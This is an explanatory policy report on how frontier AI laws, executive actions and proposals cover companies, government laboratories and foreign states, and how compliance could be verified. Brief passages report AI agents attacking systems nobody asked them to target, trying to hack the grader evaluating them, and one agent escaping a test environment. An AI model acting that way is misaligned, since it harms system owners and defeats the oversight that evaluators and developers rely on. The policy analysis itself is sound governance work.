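# Verifying and Enforcing Frontier AI Rules on Companies, Government Laboratories and Foreign States

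## What frontier AI rules require and whom they name

Frontier AI rules set safety requirements for developers of the most capable AI models. California's law, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect only in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act also applies to many of the same developers. The US federal government has so far relied on an executive order and a signed accord, both voluntary.

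These rules differ in whom they cover as well as in what they require. Suppose a large American company, a US national laboratory and a Chinese state institute each trained the same model, one that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Nearly all of the rules would apply to the company and very few to the other two, mostly because of how the rules define a frontier model and its developer.

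### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute because nobody can measure it until training is well under way, so legislators mostly use the amount of computation that goes into training instead. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, and all three American state laws set it at 10^26 FLOP.

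By a rough estimate, a training run of 10^26 operations would keep 30,000 chips busy for a little over three months. This assumes data-center chips of the generation that AI developers were buying in 2023. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run gets perhaps 40 percent of that, so the run needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. Newer chips shorten the time, but few organizations can do a run this large, and an organization doing one would know that it was.

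California's definitions, which the other two states largely copied, settle several borderline cases. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a public database of AI laws, counts the computation used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model or begun to, and who has used or intends to use that much computation. Duties can therefore apply when training starts, before anyone knows what the model can do. A firm that makes small changes to somebody else's frontier model does not appear to become a frontier developer, because it has not used that much computation itself.

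The heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the act's findings that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must consider, among other factors, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model meets them.

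All three states define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

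### What a checker would have to see

These laws center on the safety framework, a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. California requires a framework to address ten subjects, including the capability levels at which the developer would regard a model as dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must then follow its framework. But the state does not set the danger levels or prescribe the safeguards, so a company can comply by following an undemanding framework.

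Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping to a rule. Enforcement means acting to make the party comply, or responding when it does not. A rule can have one without the other. California's act lets the Attorney General sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, but provides no inspector to find the breach. The Attorney General would have to learn of it from published documents, an incident report or an employee, and the act protects employees in safety roles who come forward. The White House accord provides for auditors to look for failures but sets no penalty for them.

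How hard a duty is to verify depends on what the checker must be able to see. Duties on frontier developers fall into four kinds by this measure.

- Disclosure duties oblige a developer to publish or file something. Anyone with a web browser can check that a document exists, though not that it is true.
- Testing duties oblige a developer to find out what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network unaided. The checker needs the test records or the model itself, and enough time with it, because a reassuring result may only mean a half-hearted test.
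- Safeguard duties oblige a developer to keep protections working, such as filters on dangerous requests or controls on who can copy the weights. Protections can lapse the day after an inspection, so the checker needs a continuing view from inside.
- Limits on training forbid or cap a training run. The checker has to know where the chips are and what they are computing, before there is any finished model to test and possibly at sites that nobody has declared.

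The state laws mostly require disclosure, though companies must also keep the promises about testing and safeguards in their frameworks. None of the rules now in force caps training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the idea of a shutdown duty to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It finds no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

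### The rules in force or about to be

| Rule | Whom it covers | Threshold | Main duty | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 1, 2026) | Any "person" who trains a frontier model, with heavier duties for large developers | More than 10^26 operations; "large" means revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Yes |
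| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Nongovernmental developers of models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement on file | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028) | Nongovernmental developers | Same as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Yes |
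| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers that place such models on the EU market, wherever they are based | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP; regulators can also designate smaller models | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Developers that choose to take part | A classified benchmark of cyber capability; no compute figure | Give the government up to 30 days' early access | No |
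| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Six companies that signed | Frontier models, with no figure reported | Set up four layers of controls and audits | No |

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in that transparency report and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

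Some of these duties cover models that a company never releases. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months, and those summaries stay confidential. The developer also makes the first decision about what to redact from the documents it publishes. It may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years.

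Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds that the amended law closely tracks California's, with a few important differences. Several appear in the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California asks only how the developer approaches it. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that it has occurred. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Developers need this statement to operate, as they would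 a license, but it covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety.

Illinois has gone furthest on verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but many of its duties don't begin until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent third party for an audit every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report,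 the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the audit requirement as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is fair, but the audit is limited. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports on whether it has substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency duties. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework would be good enough to prevent a disaster. New York and California considered related outside checks but dropped them. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act included mandatory third-party evaluation, which was removed after fierce opposition, while California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and later took it out.

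The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes under Article 51 that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training computation passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate models below that line. CSIS concludes that the European regime covers more models, risks and harms than any US state law, since it extends to large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Beyond disclosure, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and must reduce the systemic risks they find. The Act does not require an outsider to carry out the evaluation.

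Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires developers to have safety practices that adequately address the risks. This is accurate for the three state acts, but it fits the European act less well because a regulator can measure a company's efforts against that act's duty to reduce systemic risks.

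### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) is mainly about cybersecurity, but it also creates a category called the "covered frontier model" in its third section and describes how models are placed in it.

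The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking what AI models can do in cyber operations. They were to use this process to derive the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, makes the decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others. The wording is somewhat unclear about whether the NSA Director decides only where the threshold lies or also which models have crossed it. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) adopts the second reading, which is more practical because somebody has to apply the test.

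Participation is voluntary for developers. A company with a model in development may ask the government whether it meets the designation. If the model does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners, for example operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public release may come later. The section explicitly rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

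This threshold depends on what a model can do rather than on a count of operations, so an efficient model trained on modest computation could be covered and a huge one with weak hacking skills could fall outside it. It covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help make a pathogen but could not break into a network would not qualify. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot work out which models are covered, whereas they roughly can with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate.

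The framework for voluntary reviews has also been hard to obtain, though the order does not call for classifying it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that a White House official said the framework was complete by the August 1 deadline, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before officials briefed them. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join a scheme they could not read. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, wrote that the administration had declined to make the framework public. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) still called for its release, arguing that Congress needed it while drafting its own legislation.

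The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, identifies three ways the order could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Review under the order is voluntary, but that same June the government also moved to limit access to models by other means. On June 12 it used an export-control directive to block non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. ARI reports that officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. The order itself created no such power, but a company deciding whether to volunteer a model for review would know that the government had other ways to restrict it.

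### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page commitment at the White House. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Companies that train and deploy frontier models, the accord provides, should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

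1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and aim to keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
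3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and sees that the company deals with what they report.

On paper, the accord goes further than California does. It covers safeguards during training and includes the outside check that California and New York left out. But it creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of repercussions for a company that falls short, and noted that companies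 can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Under Illinois law, a company also picks and pays its auditor, but the law bars financial ties, requires publication and lets the Attorney General sue if no audit takes place. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn their measures into law.

### One model, three developers

The rules most clearly cover the large American company. If it trained the weapon-capable model today, California would require a framework, a transparency report on release and a report of any critical incident. New York's act will apply from January if any part of the model's development, deployment or operation happens in that state, which is almost certain for a product sold over the internet. Illinois will require a disclosure statement from the same date and an audit a year later. The EU's AI Act would apply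 if the company offered the model in Europe. The company could still choose whether to give the federal government early access, and the model would qualify for designation under Order 14409 only if it was also good at hacking.

Whether the state laws cover a national laboratory depends largely on the word "person". New York and Illinois limit it to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, which excludes a laboratory that federal employees run. California's act does not define it. Private contractors operate most US national laboratories, and whether the laws cover those laboratories is less clear. The accord does not extend coverage to the laboratories, because all its signatories are companies.

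The Chinese state institute is even harder to reach under these rules. Because it is governmental, it is not a "person" under New York or Illinois law either. If it published the model's weights and an American firm ran them in Manhattan, the model would be operating in New York, but the duties in New York's act would still fall on a developer the act does not cover. The EU AI Act comes closer to covering the institute, because its definition of a provider includes public authorities wherever they are located. But a provider's duties begin when it places a model on the European market. China's own 2023 measures on generative AI govern services offered to the public in China and exempt institutes that develop the technology without offering such services. An institute that trained the model and kept it for the state's use would fall outside those measures and every rule in the table.

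## The case for binding private developers first

The rules now in force mostly reach companies, and some people who want stronger rules think companies are the right place to start. One government can pass a law on private developers without the consent of rival states, which a world agreement would need. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends this view in detail in two essays. OpenAI and ARI also want a federal law, but the three disagree about who should set the standards and whether officials should be able to stop a model.

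### A few companies within reach of the law

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, so there are few companies to regulate. The American ones have their offices, staff and bank accounts where American courts can reach them. The government showed that it can act on them quickly in June, when it restricted Mythos and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that Washington could make American companies slow down with almost no preparation, though some measures might need Congress. An international version would take longer to set up, because the United States and China would find it hard to agree even on who the auditors should be.

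Voluntary restraint is weaker than binding law because a company that slows down alone falls behind competitors that don't. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. A law that binds all domestic rivals at once removes much of that pressure. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort, so their statement is better evidence that the pressure exists than that domestic companies should be bound first.

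According to ARI, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and no outside standard prevented them. Amodei writes that even if most companies operate safely, it takes only "the defection of one company to put the public at risk", so he does not ask the public to rely on his own company's good behavior.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei had long supported transparency laws and export controls on chips. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that such measures were not enough, though they had felt like all that was possible. In a September essay, he called for "pacing", deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

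In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build the next generation of models, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

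The essay proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with continuing access close to that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
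3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also answers the objection that a slowdown achieves nothing unless somebody uses the time. He thinks this was a good argument against the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little about those dangers by studying them. Current models do show such behavior, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

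The second essay, which Amodei (2026) published as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, turns from a plan for companies to a plan for legislators. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports its five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks every time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
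2. Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.
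5. Legislation would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model significantly more capable than its predecessors to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He would also let states go further than federal law in most areas, and keep companies liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with both positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

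The power to block training is the largest departure from existing law, and none of the state acts contains anything like it. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to keep officials from making arbitrary or secret decisions. In the AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. Lifland would rather cap the computation that companies spend on AI research. In earlier proposals, the group preferred such limits partly because they apply to every company equally, while a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked.

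Anthropic's lobbying has been more cautious than its chief executive's essays. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Officials could seldom show that harm was imminent while a model was still in training. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

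Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, explained that the draft left some things out partly because ideas like pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The November principles are broader than the draft but still an outline. Democrats, who have promised AI legislation, take control of both houses of Congress in January, though one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration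 to veto whatever they pass.

### OpenAI's blueprint and November essay

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2 as a blueprint for federal law, builds on the three state acts. Congress would adopt their common requirements, including the yearly audit from Illinois, and add a duty to secure unreleased model weights. It would also override state laws on the same risks, which Amodei's floor would leave in place.

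The main addition is a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, would test the models and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, whether for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

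The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If the agency were understaffed, it would miss deadlines and models would be released unevaluated. OpenAI would make the evaluation compulsory only once CAISI had enough money, staff and classified computing, and it gives no date for that. The blueprint also goes beyond releases by having outsiders periodically assess developers above set capability levels on their internal use of models, their security and their progress toward recursive self-improvement. The findings would inform policymakers but would not give anyone the power to halt anything.

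On November 30, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman moved closer to supporting limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure.

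Altman and Brockman also argue that rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and the two say this came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that moves only after a developer proves its safeguards would still constrain that developer. But the proposal does not yet constrain anyone, because it has no agreed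 starting limit and nobody to check compliance.

### Who decides whether safeguards are adequate

ARI criticizes existing law for not requiring safety practices to be adequate to the risk. The same criticism applies to the proposals circulating by mid-2026, including blueprints from all three leading developers. A company could test its model, publish the results, pass an audit of its own procedures and still release a dangerous model.

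OpenAI's blueprint partly avoids this criticism, because it would have companies implement "appropriate safeguards" and explain why the remaining risks are appropriately managed. But each company would judge that for itself, and CAISI could only recommend otherwise. Amodei's later principles, from November, go further toward what ARI wants. Embedded evaluators would judge whether a company's practices are adequate, and the government could block a model whose risk was unacceptable, but neither principle defines what counts as adequate or acceptable.

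ARI's minimum conditions for a federal law include mandatory standards that developers do not set alone, penalties for failing to address the risks, and a clear procedure for restricting or pausing a model's deployment. ARI also wants the government to do the checking at first, because no independent private market for that work exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point against OpenAI's plan for private assessors, arguing that a government team could be faster because there are only about five labs to assess. However, ARI's conditions do not limit the pace of development, and their testing rules apply mainly before and after a model's public release. A company could build a far more capable model for its own use without triggering those rules, though audits of its general safety practices might still cover it.

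None of these proposals explicitly covers government laboratories. Amodei's principles place duties on companies and "the industry". The second is broader because it calls for testing frontier models whoever trains them, but a government that tested its own laboratory's models would be judging its own work. ARI refers to "developers" without saying whether the term includes public bodies. Altman and Brockman address their commitment to "every frontier lab", which could include a state laboratory, but they offer no way to hold such a laboratory to it.

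OpenAI's blueprint comes closest to covering a government laboratory, though only indirectly. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems on government computers without a recognized safety evaluation. A model that a national laboratory trained for itself would presumably need an evaluation too. However, the rule would apply only to the model's use, after training was over.

This gap matters less while companies build the leading models, which is a fair reason to begin with them. But Amodei's argument about defection applies to any defector. If one careless company can endanger everyone, a careless government-backed laboratory can too.

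### The lead over China

The usual objection to national rules is that China may take the lead if American companies must wait and Chinese ones need not. Amodei takes this seriously, and rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. To protect the American lead while companies slow down, he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese remote access to data centers, guard model weights and algorithms more closely, and crack down on distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

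Figures from the AI Futures Project partly support him. The group estimates the American lead at 4 to 8 months. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so slower American development would slow China too. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether. It also thinks racing could shorten the lead, because American companies cannot yet keep a determined state from stealing their models, and a Chinese developer might have the most dangerous ones soon after they were built.

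On these estimates the United States has roughly a year to spend, at the bottom of the "year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

### Anthropic's delay and how much time it buys

Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

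The AI Futures Project modeled how these steps would affect the timing of dangerous capabilities. According to Lifland, the training delay postpones those capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The estimate does not count whatever the company gained by securing its systems.

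Waiting periods do more, because they interrupt models speeding up their own development. If companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration, the model's median delay would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. With Amodei's 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. These longer delays assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and finds 37 days for the 14-day wait and 126 for a 60-day wait. Researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. Both sets of estimates rest on one model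 with wide uncertainty, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest that Amodei recommends for the whole industry. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from competition and investors. If that is right, it strengthens the argument for a law, since even the company that proposed the wait is unwilling to observe it in full unless its competitors do too. But by Gould and Bostock's figures, a law imposing the full 60 days would gain about four months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from his fifth principle, which is the least developed.

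Lifland supports most of the proposed legislation but thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead allows. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

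## The case for rules that bind every major state

Others think that rules on private companies cannot work by themselves, however strict they are, because dangerous work can move from a regulated company to another country or to a government program. On this view, a state will not hold back for long unless it has evidence that its rivals are holding back too, so the rules have to bind states, including the work in their own laboratories.

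### Where the work can go

A developer can be in a different country from its chips. Chinese organizations already rent computing power in data centers abroad, and in November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on the advanced chips in those data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A strict American law would still cover an American company that rented chips overseas, but it would have much less power over a new company that investors set up elsewhere with the same engineers.

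A government can also train frontier models itself. A military might want a model all the more if it were too dangerous for a company to train, and the New York and Illinois acts do not apply to public bodies. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, observes that American AI companies have become central collaborators in national security. The government therefore already works with the companies whose staff and data centers a public program would need.

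Restraint in one country does not automatically spread to others. When Amodei and other company leaders called for pacing AI development in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Singer attributes the dismissal partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy, and thinks Beijing may change its mind once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Until then, American rules would slow American companies and affect Chinese ones only indirectly.

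### Why a state will not hold back on trust

The table below shows the outcomes when two states, A and B, each choose to hold back or race. The payoffs are invented, with higher numbers better and A's listed first in each cell. Each state does best by racing alone, which gives it a lead, and worst by holding back alone. Both prefer holding back together to racing each other, because a race is dangerous.

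| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its own.

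Now suppose that each state has a probability *p* of discovering that the other is racing, early enough to start racing too. Discovery leaves the cheater with 1 instead of 4, so cheating on a state that holds back is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, on average. Holding back is worth 3. Cheating stops paying once *p* is above one third. If each state discovers cheating 80 percent of the time, the payoffs become:

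| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| **A races** | 1.6, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to hold back, A now does better by holding back too, which yields 3 rather than the 1.6 from racing. If A expects B to race, racing is still slightly better, at 1 against 0.8. Detection therefore reduces the trust that cooperation requires, but does not guarantee cooperation. At 80 percent detection, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that B will too. At 50 percent, A would need to think that chance is more than one in two. With no detection, A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. The argument from mutual assurance is that states can safely hold back when each can see that the others are doing so.

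The detection rate needed to deter cheating depends on how much a lead is worth. If the payoff for racing alone were 10 instead of 4, cheating would remain worthwhile until detection reached about 78 percent. If a state feared that its own racing would probably destroy it, the payoff for racing alone would drop below 3 and the state would have no reason to cheat.

### MIRI's case for an agreement to halt or limit development

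The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has that fear. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart asserts that building powerful AI under current conditions "most likely kills everyone on Earth". A government that believed this would want to stop building it even if its rivals continued. But it could not be sure that its rivals believed this too, so MIRI thinks leaders who agree to halt or limit AI development will need to verify each other's compliance.

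Verifying an agreement between states would require knowing where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Inspectors might visit data centers to count chips, much as inspectors counted nuclear weapons under the START treaties, and check that nobody was using the chips for a large training run. The agreement would bind states, and through them everyone who holds chips on their territory. It would apply to a US national laboratory or a Chinese state institute as much as to a company, regardless of how a statute defines a "person", because inspectors would count the same kinds of chips in each.

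MIRI expects states to be harder to police than companies, which it considers less adversarial and less willing to break the law. A state, for example, could take a chip apart to fake its location. MIRI therefore considers some of its methods excessive for domestic use. It also warns that monitoring large data centers would encourage cheaters to spread their training across many small ones.

The payoff table suggests an order in which states should join, although the summary does not set one. The states capable of winning a race would have to join at the same time, since neither would want to hold back first. Smaller states could join later, as long as they did not have enough chips to race.

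### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes four institutions in a plan that starts with companies and gradually brings in states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which commits most of the world's states to forgo nuclear weapons.

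| Institution | Whom it binds | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Companies that train models in the country or have their headquarters there | Require risk assessments before training, tighter security and data-center audits; in time, regulators might have to approve training runs and releases |
| International AI Agency, an "IAEA for AI" | States that take part | Bring national rules into line, monitor compliance, and share research and benefits |
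| Secure Chips Agreement, an "NPT for AI" | States that import advanced chips | Deny those chips to any state whose regulation the agency has not certified |
| US-led allied public-private partnership | The United States, its allies and participating companies | Train frontier models jointly at highly secured sites |

Access to chips gives companies and states the same incentive to take part. A company that refused oversight could not assemble enough chips for a frontier training run, and a state that refused certification could not import them. Belfield thinks these controls would be easier to arrange than controls on nuclear goods. Each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

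The international agency would grow out of the testing institutes that allied governments had already set up. They would first run joint evaluations, then agree on safeguards at AI summits, monitor compliance and finally test inspections of data centers. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and expand if the pilot went well. It would then bring in the remaining projects and finally make agreements with adversaries.

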